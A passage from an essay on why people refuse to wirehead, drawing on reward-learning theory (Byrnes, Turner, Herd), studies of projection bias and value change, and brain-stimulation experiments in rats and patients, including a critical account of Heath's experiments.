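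That last step does not fully explain why most people refuse the wire. Someone who cares mostly about feeling good, and only a little about children and work, has no strong drive but would still accept it. For most people to refuse, credit must have gone to other things often enough that those things outweigh feeling good.

Another participant in an online discussion with Byrnes doubted that learning within one lifetime could produce people's attachment to the real world. A very simple learner might care about pictures of a dog as much as about the dog. A smarter one would care about the dog, and a slightly smarter one might notice that the dog matters only because of a signal in its own head. Learning would have to stop at the right level, and the participant thought it more likely that evolution had built the attachment in.

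Byrnes replied that the pictures lose their appeal with experience because they bring no reward. He compared them to jazz for a woman who has always loved it but is now depressed. She puts a record on, gets nothing from it, and soon stops trying. A wire would bring reward, so experience would not protect anyone who had tried it. But before trying the wire, he argued, a person judges it with a value function that it has not yet changed.

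The same reasoning covers self-deception. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes says that if a villain threatened to blow up the moon, he would not make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A commenter replied that people deceive themselves like this all the time. Byrnes's theory allows for that, since the value function responds to a plan as the person thinks of it. "Going to the gym" and "going to the gym to get ripped" can differ in appeal even if the exercise is identical. People who deceive themselves rarely think of the plan as self-deception, so they may never reject it on the basis of their current values.

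### What a few uses would do

The update rule for learning from reward shows how trying a wire could change Ruth's choice. Suppose that an evening on the wire starts with a value of 0, because imagining it leaves her indifferent, and that an evening with friends has a value of 6. The wire delivers a reward of 10, and her learning rate is 0.3. Each time she uses it, its value *V* changes as follows:

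V ← V + 0.3(10 − V)

| Use | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Third | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.57 |

After three uses, the wire has a higher value than an evening with her friends. Its value after *n* uses is 10(1 − 0.7ⁿ). If Ruth always picks the evening with the higher value, she will never use the wire, and its value will stay at 0. But if she uses it on three evenings out of curiosity or on a dare, she will choose it on the fourth without encouragement. With a learning rate of 0.1, she would need nine uses to reach that point, and with 0.5 only two.

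The starting value also matters. If the idea disgusted her and she initially valued the wire at −5, its value would overtake that of her friends on the fourth use, one evening later than without the disgust.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- *Planning.* Ruth can work through the table herself, see where it leads, and stop after the first evening. The model covers only choice by habit.
- *Everything the wire displaces.* It treats the wire as a pleasant evening with no effect on her children or her job.
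- *Changes in the reward.* Repeated use of a drug can dull its effect, so the 10 might shrink. Her evenings with friends might change too.
- *A signal that never fades.* If the wire acted on dopamine neurons, it might produce the prediction error itself. The error would then stay at 10 however well she predicted it, and the value would go 3, 6, 9, 12 and keep rising. Dudhabhate and Costa mention that some researchers explain addiction by errors of this unbounded kind, though others dispute it.
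- *Wanting and liking.* One number stands for both how strongly the wire draws her and how much she enjoys it.

The brain may not store such numbers. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv question the common assumption that some neurons serve to encode value. Many neurons become more active as an option becomes more attractive, but that alone does not mean they encode its value. If Hayden and Niv are right, the table could still predict what Ruth would do, even though her brain would not store the numbers in it.

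### Whether enough exploration leads to the wire

Convergence theorems in reinforcement learning seem to count against Byrnes and Turner's view. The theorems give conditions under which a learner is certain to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. If wireheading earns the most reward, a learner that meets those conditions will end up wireheading.

One method with such a guarantee is value iteration. It keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from the situations that can follow it:

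value of a situation ← the highest, over all actions, of (immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. High values spread backwards through the table one step at a time. Suppose a drug is worth 100 and is ten steps away, with nothing rewarding on the way. If γ is 0.9, the drug adds about 35 to the value of the starting point, so a learner whose best local option is worth 20 will set off to get it. Turner uses a similar case, with cocaine on the far side of the world, to show that if the theorems applied to people, everyone would be on their way to it.

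Turner argues that people do not become reward maximizers because they do not meet the conditions under which learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration starts with a complete model of the world and its rewards. Learners without one generally have to try every action in every situation repeatedly, and a person who did that would soon die. People also choose what to explore, and someone who understands addiction can decide not to try cocaine. Turner therefore recommends keeping cocaine away from children until they are old enough to understand what it would do.

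This answers the theorems as stated, but much less exploration than they require could still be enough to make someone prefer the wire. If Ruth tried the wire at random on one evening in a hundred, she would reach her third use after about 300 evenings on average, and from then on she would prefer it. She is protected because she doesn't explore at random. People first exposed by a surgeon or a friend may not have that protection, and we would need evidence on drug use to know how many of them carry on.

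In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes agrees with the critics that learning sculpts motivations to fit future reward ever more closely. He warns that the fit can become too close, and that a perfect fit would lead to wireheading. He thinks people care about things other than reward partly because this process never finishes.

### Whether human values are forecasts of reward

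Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who also writes about AI, thinks that values are much more closely tied to reward. Many artificial learners have two parts, an actor that chooses what to do and a critic that estimates how good things are. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd proposes that human values are the output of a critic in the brain. To value something is to estimate the total future reward it will lead to, with later rewards counting for less:

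value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. In the most ambitious version, someone who says that she values freedom has a concept of freedom that triggers dopamine. Kaj Sotala had made a similar proposal in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

Herd cites brain scans in which money and social approval produce similar activity, and recordings from monkeys whose dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a drink of water, even though the information doesn't change the drink. He says this evidence is consistent with his view but doesn't directly prove it. He also acknowledges that if merely thinking about freedom produced reward, people could wirehead by daydreaming. To prevent this, the critic would have to learn to distinguish imagining freedom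 from having a plan to achieve it, which he thinks is easy enough.

A commenter objected that although heroin would greatly excite his reward system, it would be wrong to say that he prefers heroin. He argued that his aversion came from the particular history of rewards in his life, and that examining his reward circuitry alone wouldn't reveal it. Herd answered that the critic keeps him off heroin, because when he thinks about the drug he also thinks about withdrawal and the squalor of the addicts in *Trainspotting*. Without those thoughts, he said, the critic would predict that heroin would be wonderful.

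Herd and Byrnes agree on much of the mechanism but disagree about how to interpret a refusal of the wire. If Ruth's love for her children is a forecast of reward, she has probably made a forecasting error and would accept the wire if she were better informed. She has made no error if her love is simply about her children. Her refusal doesn't show which reading is right, because Herd can say that her forecast does not yet reflect the facts, and Byrnes agrees that value functions are slow to respond to facts learned at second hand.

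In a later discussion, Herd went further and argued that humans do plan for reward, but badly. He thinks people judge a future roughly, from a few vivid scenes, so the very unpleasant thought of abandoning their family can outweigh decades of bliss. He expects more capable and rational people to pursue reward more accurately and to be more likely to enter Nozick's experience machine. Turner's account gives no reason to expect this, because greater intelligence would only help people pursue what they already care about.

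Herd brings up people who sacrifice their lives for others. He has to treat many of these sacrifices as miscalculations, because people receive no reward after they die. Turner can say that these people acted on what they value, which seems closer to how they would describe it.

Another critic argued that even a learning rule that only repeats what worked can produce a learner that tracks reward. Suppose a simple neural network learns to choose the left of two levers because the left one gives reward. If the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until a lot more training changes it. Once trained, a network that also receives a record of its recent rewards can switch after about five failures, with no further training. People resemble the second network, since they notice when something stops being rewarding and try something else. This shows that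 people can track reward and plan around it, but not that they want it above everything else, since a person who changes restaurants after five bad meals may just want a good dinner.

### Whether hearsay and imagination change what people value

Byrnes's cocaine example depends on the claim that reading or hearing about a reward does little to change the value function. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the classical theory of dopamine makes the stronger assumption that values change only through direct experience. They report several findings that do not fit this assumption. For instance, when experimenters make a particular food less desirable, the dopamine response to that food drops immediately, before the animal can relearn its value by trial and error.

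*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dopamine reflects value that an animal has only inferred. In tasks of this type, rats first learn that one neutral cue leads to another, and later that the second cue leads to food. The experimenters never pair the first cue with food. In the final test, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward learning, reflected the first cue's inferred value. Similarly, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) found that dopamine in mice tracked their beliefs about which of two options was currently the good one, which they could not observe directly.

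These animals combined facts they had experienced separately, but human imagination can do more. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people to choose repeatedly between acquaintances they felt neutral about, and then to imagine a scene with the one they had chosen. In a pleasant scene, the acquaintance might wish the participant a happy birthday, and in an unpleasant one, return the participant's bicycle broken. The scenes were pleasant 80 per cent of the time for some acquaintances and 30 per cent of the time for others.

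People came to choose the first group more often and liked them more afterwards, although nothing had actually happened between them. The researchers compared five models, and the one that fitted best used the same kind of update rule as Ruth's table, with imagined pleasantness in place of reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, correlated with the prediction errors, though the scans did not measure dopamine itself. Liking for the second group did not fall, so the study shows that imagination can raise a value but not that it can lower one.

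People may also pick up values by watching others. Rigoli describes a study in which small children did not care about receiving a plastic disc until they had seen other children get one. After that, they did better at a task when the prize was a disc. But he finds no demonstration yet that simply telling people to pursue a thing makes them want it for its own sake, because they may pursue it only to win approval.

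Direct experience is therefore not the only thing that changes values, and the strictest version of Byrnes's claim is wrong. The findings fit his more modest claim that hearsay changes values much less than experience does. The people in the imagination study knew what a birthday greeting feels like, but someone who has never felt anything like the wire has little to draw on when she imagines it. If she can imagine a pleasantness of at most 2, the same update rule will never raise the wire's value above 2, however often she pictures it, and she will still prefer an evening with friends, which she values at 6. A former user who remembers a pleasantness of 10 could imagine the wire far better, and might come to want it again without touching it.

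## Experiments on how present wants colour judgements of the future

Suppose Ruth turns down the wire and says she can't imagine enjoying it much. She is mispredicting what she would want later. If she says instead that she would certainly love it but her children matter more, she has predicted her later wants correctly and refuses to be guided by them.

Only this kind of refusal supports the argument that people judge a future by their current values. If Ruth mispredicts, she might be trying to follow the later-values rule and would accept the wire if she predicted correctly. Most experiments on the subject record only what people choose, and misprediction and refusal can lead to the same choice.

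### Snacks chosen hungry or full

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. Each person chose a snack to receive in a week's time. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. The experimenters approached half the people just after lunch, when most were full, and half late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. They also told each person which of those two times the snack would arrive. This made four groups of 50, and the percentage choosing an unhealthy snack differed a good deal between them:

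| | Will be hungry when the snack comes | Will be full when the snack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78 | 42 |
| Full when choosing | 56 | 26 |

(Another count in the paper gives 44 rather than 42.)

People took their future hunger into account. On average, expecting to be hungry raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by about 33 percentage points. But being hungry when choosing also raised it by about 19 points, even though hunger today has no effect on hunger next week. Chance alone would produce so large an effect of present hunger less than once in 250 experiments.

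### A formula for projection bias

Economists call this pattern projection bias. According to Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Their formula places the prediction somewhere between the truth and the present:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

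If α is 0, the person predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects to have exactly the tastes she has today.

The snack experiment allows a rough estimate of α. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest inferring people's true tastes from the groups whose hunger was the same both times. In those groups, 78 per cent of hungry people and 26 per cent of full people picked chocolate. Full people choosing for a hungry afternoon should therefore have picked it 78 per cent of the time, but only 56 per cent did. The shortfall is 22 points out of a possible 52, so α is about 0.42. For hungry people choosing for after lunch, it is about 0.31. These figures are crude, because the percentage of a group that picks chocolate does not measure how much any one person values it.

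The wire was worth 2.0 by Ruth's present values and 10 by the values she would have on it, while ordinary life was worth 6.8. Suppose that she sincerely wants to follow the later-values rule but has an α of 0.42. She will predict that the wire is worth

(0.58 × 10) + (0.42 × 2.0) = 6.64

and refuse it. With an α of 0.31, she would predict 7.52 and accept.

This is the same formula as Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves, with 1 − α in place of the weight on the later self. Ruth would arrive at 6.64 if she underestimated how much she would value the wire, or if she estimated it perfectly but gave her wired self only 58 per cent of the weight. Nobody could tell which she had done by watching her choose. If someone convinced her of how much she would value the wire, she would change her mind only if she had underestimated it.

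Loewenstein and colleagues treat projection bias purely as misprediction. Some of the evidence they review supports this, because the experimenters asked for predictions rather than choices. In one study, people who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and was rewarded for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups adjusted towards the other's price, but not far enough. In another study, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later. Those who got a kidney had overestimated it, and those who didn't had underestimated it.

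Nobody in these studies was refusing anything, so their errors were real mispredictions, and misprediction probably explains some of people's reluctance to wirehead. It can also make people too willing to try something. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who starts smoking, planning to quit at graduation, but continues because she underestimated how addictive cigarettes are. Ruth could make the same mistake by trying the wire for a few evenings, confident that she would still prefer her friends.

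### What heroin users would pay for a later dose

Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues looked for the same bias in 13 people addicted to heroin who had stopped using it and were taking the substitute buprenorphine. Jarrett (2007) describes the study in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. Over eight weeks, the patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive five days later, when their regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after a dose, and at $60 when they were craving. While craving, they valued an extra dose given immediately at $75.

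The researchers concluded that comfortable patients underestimate what it is like to be deprived. That may well be right, but these patients were also trying to stay off heroin. A comfortable patient might know how badly he would want the extra dose and still think he would be better off with the cash. In a later study, *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, patients on methadone bid less for items they associated more strongly with drugs. The researchers had expected this because the patients wanted treatment to work. Craving weakened the effect. The items were for sale at the time rather than in the future, but the study suggests that patients' goals, as well as poor forecasting, can lower what they will pay.

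Impatience is a less likely explanation. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes a study in which 13 buprenorphine patients gave less weight to later rewards, both money and heroin, when they were deprived. That would make a dose five days away seem less valuable during craving, but the patients in Badger's study valued it more.

### Choosing for the hunger to come

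People also buy a week's worth of food after a large meal. If they valued food only by their present appetite, they would buy very little.

Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011), in *The value of foresight*, modelled the ability to anticipate future needs. Their simulated agent has two drives, hunger and thirst, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and it predicts how they will change as it eats, drinks and waits. It values each reward by how strong it expects the relevant drive to be when it gets the reward. Its satisfaction equals the size of the reward or the strength of the drive, whichever is smaller.

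In one simulation, the agent starts with a hunger of 4 and no thirst. It can turn left or right in a maze, and either way it first finds 3 units of food. After that, it finds 4 more units of food on the left or 2 units of water on the right. An agent that considers only its present hunger goes left. An agent with foresight predicts that after the first meal its hunger will have fallen to 1 and its thirst will have risen to 2. More food would then give it a satisfaction of 1 and water would give it 2, so it goes right.

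The simulations show that this kind of foresight is useful, but not that people have it. Pezzulo and Rigoli cite an experiment with western scrub-jays, which store food. Experimenters taught the birds to expect no food in certain conditions, then unexpectedly let them store some. The birds stored more when they expected to go hungry, though researchers disagree about whether they imagine the future as humans do. The snack experiment is better evidence for humans because expected hunger clearly affected what people chose.

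Ruth can buy food on a full stomach and still judge by her current values, because she already wants to eat well on Thursday. The model challenges the argument more if we also apply it to values. The simulated agent has no attachment to its present drives, so if it could, it would swap them for ones that are easier to satisfy, as a follower of the later-values rule would. But the maze simulations cover only hunger and thirst, and a drive that returns every few hours is much easier to predict than a change in what a person loves.

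### Whether people foresee that their values will change

People may not expect their values to change much. If Ruth believes she would love her children just as much on the wire, she would refuse under either the current-values rule or the later-values rule, so her refusal doesn't show which one she follows.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults to rate how important ten basic values were to them, including hedonism, success and security. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that a 30-year-old's forecast and a 40-year-old's recollection covered the same decade. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was wider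 for values than for personality or favourites, such as music and food, in similar studies. It was smaller among older people but still present in those over fifty.

In a further study of 170 people, some said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and their average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see, in the coming week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago, and their average was $80. People seem to overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now, even though their tastes may change.

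One objection is that the study relied on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had already compared their personality results with a survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the survey participants scored 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change. The researchers did not make this comparison for values.

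*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* did include values. It followed the same people over time and found that, on average, they underestimated how much they would change. Looking back, they also underestimated how much they had changed, so faulty memory may have made the gap in the 2013 study look smaller than it was. People specifically overlooked changes for the worse. Ceasing to love one's children would be such a change, so Ruth might underestimate that risk in particular.

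The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection, which Berreby recounts on the website Big Think. A person can expect to change a lot overall and still be right to predict no change on each particular question. Suppose each of five favourites, such as a food or a hobby, has a 40 per cent chance of changing over ten years. The best guess for each is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 92 per cent. The same is true of ratings. Someone who rates success at 7 and thinks she is equally likely to end up at 5 or 9 should predict 7, even though she expects to change by 2 points. But Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people the general question of how much they had changed as a person and how much they would. They too predicted less change than they reported, which is harder to explain with Ellenberg's argument.

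Researchers later disagreed about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change, and the answer depends on how change is counted. Harris and Busseri used a survey that had questioned the same Americans three times over about two decades, and concluded that most people did not underestimate the change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and concluded the opposite. In their reply, Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, showed that both results can be found in the data. When direction was ignored, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and experienced 0.97. Yet only 36 per cent underestimated the change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent overestimated it. When direction was counted,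 people in their thirties, forties and fifties generally expected more improvement than they got.

Ellenberg's arithmetic applies here too, so a gap of 0.15 points could easily arise without any mistake. Life satisfaction also differs from values. I think people probably do underestimate how much their values will change, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. None of these studies tested whether people who foresee a change in their values would let it guide them.

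### Choosing whether to become a parent

Some choices make it especially hard for people to know what they will want. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have known without having it and changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. She argues that choosing such an experience depends on the subjective value of the life that follows, meaning what it is like to live it, which a person can't know beforehand. If she is right, people cannot make these choices rationally in the usual way, by comparing how good each life would be for them.

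Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) doubted that people choose on this basis. They asked people to imagine deciding whether to have a child, become a vampire or live on an Earth ruled by aliens, and to rate six considerations. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, repeated the question about children with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. The average ratings, from 0 to 10, were in the same order both times:

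| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Whether it fits one's life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Whether one is happy for one's personality to change | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli reasoned that people can decide rationally about parenthood without knowing what it feels like, provided that feeling carries less than half of the total weight. Its share of the ratings was about 17 per cent. But it was almost impossible for its share to reach half, because there were six considerations, each rated no higher than 10, and its rating would have had to equal the other five combined.

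Chituc and colleagues objected that people often give little weight to things they can't assess, even when they care about them. A diamond buyer who can't judge clarity, for example, will go by size. To test this, they offered participants an imaginary trip to a possible future, where they would spend 24 hours as a parent and return with vivid memories of it. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those said they would pay. The median price was $150, although a few very large offers raised the mean to $137,450. Of those who leaned towards having children but weren't certain, 96 per cent would go, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they didn't want children. Curiosity about time travel alone wouldn't explain why the uncertain participants were the most eager to go.

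So people seem to care what parenthood will feel like, but that doesn't mean they would choose by the values of the parent they might become. Someone judging by her current values would also want the trip, to find out how happy she would be and what would happen to her work and friendships. The ratings suggest that expected feelings are one consideration among several. Whether parenthood fits a person's present goals scored slightly higher than how it would feel.

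The people who declined the trip are more relevant to wireheading. Some feared a bad experience, but others said they were certain they didn't want children and so had nothing to gain from the trip. They may have been refusing in advance to let their later feelings count, or they may have assumed they would dislike being a parent, but nobody asked them which.

### Choosing against a want one can foresee

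The office workers in Amsterdam provide better evidence of refusal, because Read and van Leeuwen went back a week later and let everyone choose again, this time any snack they liked, to eat straight away.

In the group that was full on both occasions, 26 per cent had asked for an unhealthy snack in advance, but on the day about 70 per cent took one, judging by the paper's counts. Of the 37 people in this group who had chosen fruit, 62 per cent switched to an unhealthy snack. Almost nobody in any group switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

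Projection bias can't explain this, since these people were as full when they planned as when they ate. Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch by the extra weight that people give to whatever they can have immediately. In their example, a healthy option gives a benefit of 25 at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one gives 100 at first and 100 later. Suppose that people count everything beyond the present moment at half its value:

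| | Healthy option | Unhealthy option |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for now | 25 + (0.5 × 200) = 125 | 100 + (0.5 × 100) = 150 |
| Choosing in advance | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The same person therefore plans to eat fruit and then takes the chocolate.

Read and van Leeuwen think that the workers knew what they would want, because they could judge from the appetite they already had. On this view, they were like smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing how strong the desire is but willing to demand self-control only of their future selves. Ulysses similarly knew that he would want to go to the Sirens once he heard them, so he had himself tied to the mast.

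If this is right, ordinary people foresee a want and choose against it, as the argument about wireheading requires. I find it plausible but not certain. Nobody asked the workers what they expected to want, and they may not have expected to be tempted, because choosing a snack for next week doesn't feel like having a chocolate bar within reach, even to someone equally full.

Temptation also differs from the change Ruth faces. A worker who takes the chocolate may regret it by the evening, whereas Ruth might be content for decades after being wired. It is easier to justify overruling a brief urge that the person's values will outlast than overruling a later self who will permanently disagree.

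In a direct test, researchers would ask people what they would choose and how they expect to feel about it afterwards, give them convincing evidence of how people in that position do feel, and then let them choose again. Anyone who had refused only because they mispredicted their feelings should change their mind. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research that comes close to the middle step. Healthy people tend to rate life with a serious illness lower than patients do, and when researchers got them to think carefully about how people adapt, their predictions sometimes moved closer to the patients' reports. A study of refusal would also have to measure whether people's choices changed.

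## Electrical stimulation of the reward system in animals and patients

Nobody has run a test like that with real electrodes. But since the 1950s, researchers have let rats press levers to stimulate their own brains, and a few patients have had electrodes that they could control or ask a doctor to turn up. The rat experiments show how hard an animal will work for stimulation once it has had some. The patients could also say what it felt like and whether they wanted more.

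### How hard rats work for stimulation

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident. Shizgal's *Brain Stimulation Reward* recounts that one of their electrodes missed its target, a region involved in arousal, and ended up further forward in the brain. The rat kept returning to wherever it had last received current, and Olds soon trained it to press a lever for more.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, tested several parts of the brain. Four of their rats had electrodes towards the front of the septal area. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, these rats spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time responding while the lever delivered current, and 6 to 21 per cent after the experimenters turned the current off. Shizgal says this is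 typical, and that rats usually give up quickly on a lever that no longer works.

Popular accounts often credit this experiment with the results of later ones. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, shows the electrodes in the hypothalamus and the rats pressing thousands of times an hour. A French teaching page from ENS Lyon describes a rat with a septal electrode that presses without pause and no longer takes time to eat. Some rats did press thousands of times an hour, and some did stop eating, but both behaviors depended heavily on where the electrode was.

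Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives the rates for different sites:

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum (midbrain) | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |

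Many sites had no such effect. In an early survey of 76 electrodes scattered through the brain, 36 made rats seek more stimulation, 11 made them avoid the pedal, and 29 did neither.

To measure how badly rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds increased the shock to the rat's feet until the rat would no longer cross. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

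Olds used a maze with a pedal at the end to test whether the current merely set off a compulsion to press again. On their first run of the day, rats took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They had received no current since the day before, so they were hurrying towards something they remembered.

In the most famous result, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with septal electrodes did tire of pressing. One pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. The story of a septal rat that never stops therefore combines results from two different animals.

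One explanation of this persistence is that the current directly produces a prediction error, which therefore never fades. Shizgal describes this as a serious proposal, but it implies that the lever's learned value should eventually reach a ceiling whether the current is strong or weak. Rats with long experience should then have no preference between the two currents, yet they still choose the stronger one. The proposal may be consistent with this result if the electrode reaches the dopamine neurons through other cells. The rat's expectation of reward could then dampen these neurons' burst of firing, and the lever's value would level off at a height that depended on the current.

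### When rats gave up food

In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy let rats eat only in a chamber where they could also get strong electrical stimulation. The rats worked for the stimulation instead of eating and, as Shizgal puts it, starved themselves.

Only some rats give up food and water for stimulation. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) implanted electrodes in 22 rats and kept the 16 that reliably pressed a lever for stimulation. Each day for four days, the rats went without water for 23 and a half hours, then spent half an hour in a box with one lever for water and another for stimulation. The researchers later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost completely ignored the water, and the same eight ignored the food. The other eight kept drinking and eating at a steady rate.

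Seven of the eight rats that went without food had an electrode directly in the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. The eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle.

The experimenters had taped the pattern of stimulation that each rat gave itself. They now played it back while only the water or food lever worked, so that the rat got the current without having to press for it. Under these conditions, even the rats that had previously gone without food ate and drank about as much as usual. They had neglected food because they had to choose between two levers and preferred the one that delivered the current, not because the current had stopped their hunger or thirst.

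If Ruth had to keep pressing a button, she couldn't look after her children while using the wire, even if she loved them as much as ever. But if the wire ran on its own, she could do both, provided she still wanted to look after them.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients in the 1950s, and gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves.

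One patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks that counted how often he stimulated each of several points in his brain. According to HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, he pressed the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also controlled his narcolepsy, which was reason enough to press it. A patient with epilepsy also used the septal button most and enjoyed it.

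In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), his report on two such patients, Heath cautiously concluded that they would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Later writers who cite Heath as proof that electrodes cause bliss tend to leave this out.

In another experiment from 1963, Heath's group implanted electrodes in eight structures in the brain of a 35-year-old man and gave him a lever and a button. During the experiment, the researchers changed which electrode each control activated and how strong the current was, so the man could decide when to press but not what pressing did to him. An article on the ethics of brain stimulation, *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, treats this as a clear case of mind control.

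The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly with suicidal depression. In one three-hour session he pressed his button about 1,500 times, or once every seven seconds. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that, by Heath's account, B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested vigorously when the session ended.

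Heath wanted to cure B-19 of his attraction to men as well as his depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe using the stimulation to bring about arousal and sex with a woman, who was a prostitute according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*. The Mind Hacks article also says that B-19 consented to the implant. But he was suicidal and his doctor regarded his sexuality as an illness, so he was in a poor position to refuse. BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the experiment "shabby and shameful".

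The abuse also weakens the evidence. Moan and Heath were trying to show that they could use pleasure to change a man's behaviour, and they decided which of his words and actions to report.

### A woman who asked others to limit her use

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. She had an electrode in the right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensations from the body, and a dial she could use to adjust the current herself. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she kept the current at three-quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full power, though the bursts did not bring her to orgasm.

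Mind Hacks quotes the case report at length. At worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family commitments. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to adjust the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current, despite several earlier episodes of a racing heart. In the last two years the report covers, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she always demanded it back.

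According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the patient had no interest in her husband and children. The case report doesn't go that far, and her pleas would be hard to explain if she had cared only about the dial. She probably kept enough of her old values to see what she was losing but could not act on them for long. That would make her more like someone struggling with temptation, as Pettigrew describes it, than like the contented Ruth who has been on the wire for years.

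"People do not wirehead" can mean, among other things, that people judge wireheading to be bad for them or that they don't do it. Her behaviour separates these two meanings, because she could judge that the stimulation was bad for her but couldn't stop.

### Two patients who wanted to stay happy

In the next two cases, a doctor controlled the stimulation. Both patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder and were receiving deep brain stimulation, in which a battery under the skin sends current to electrodes in the brain.

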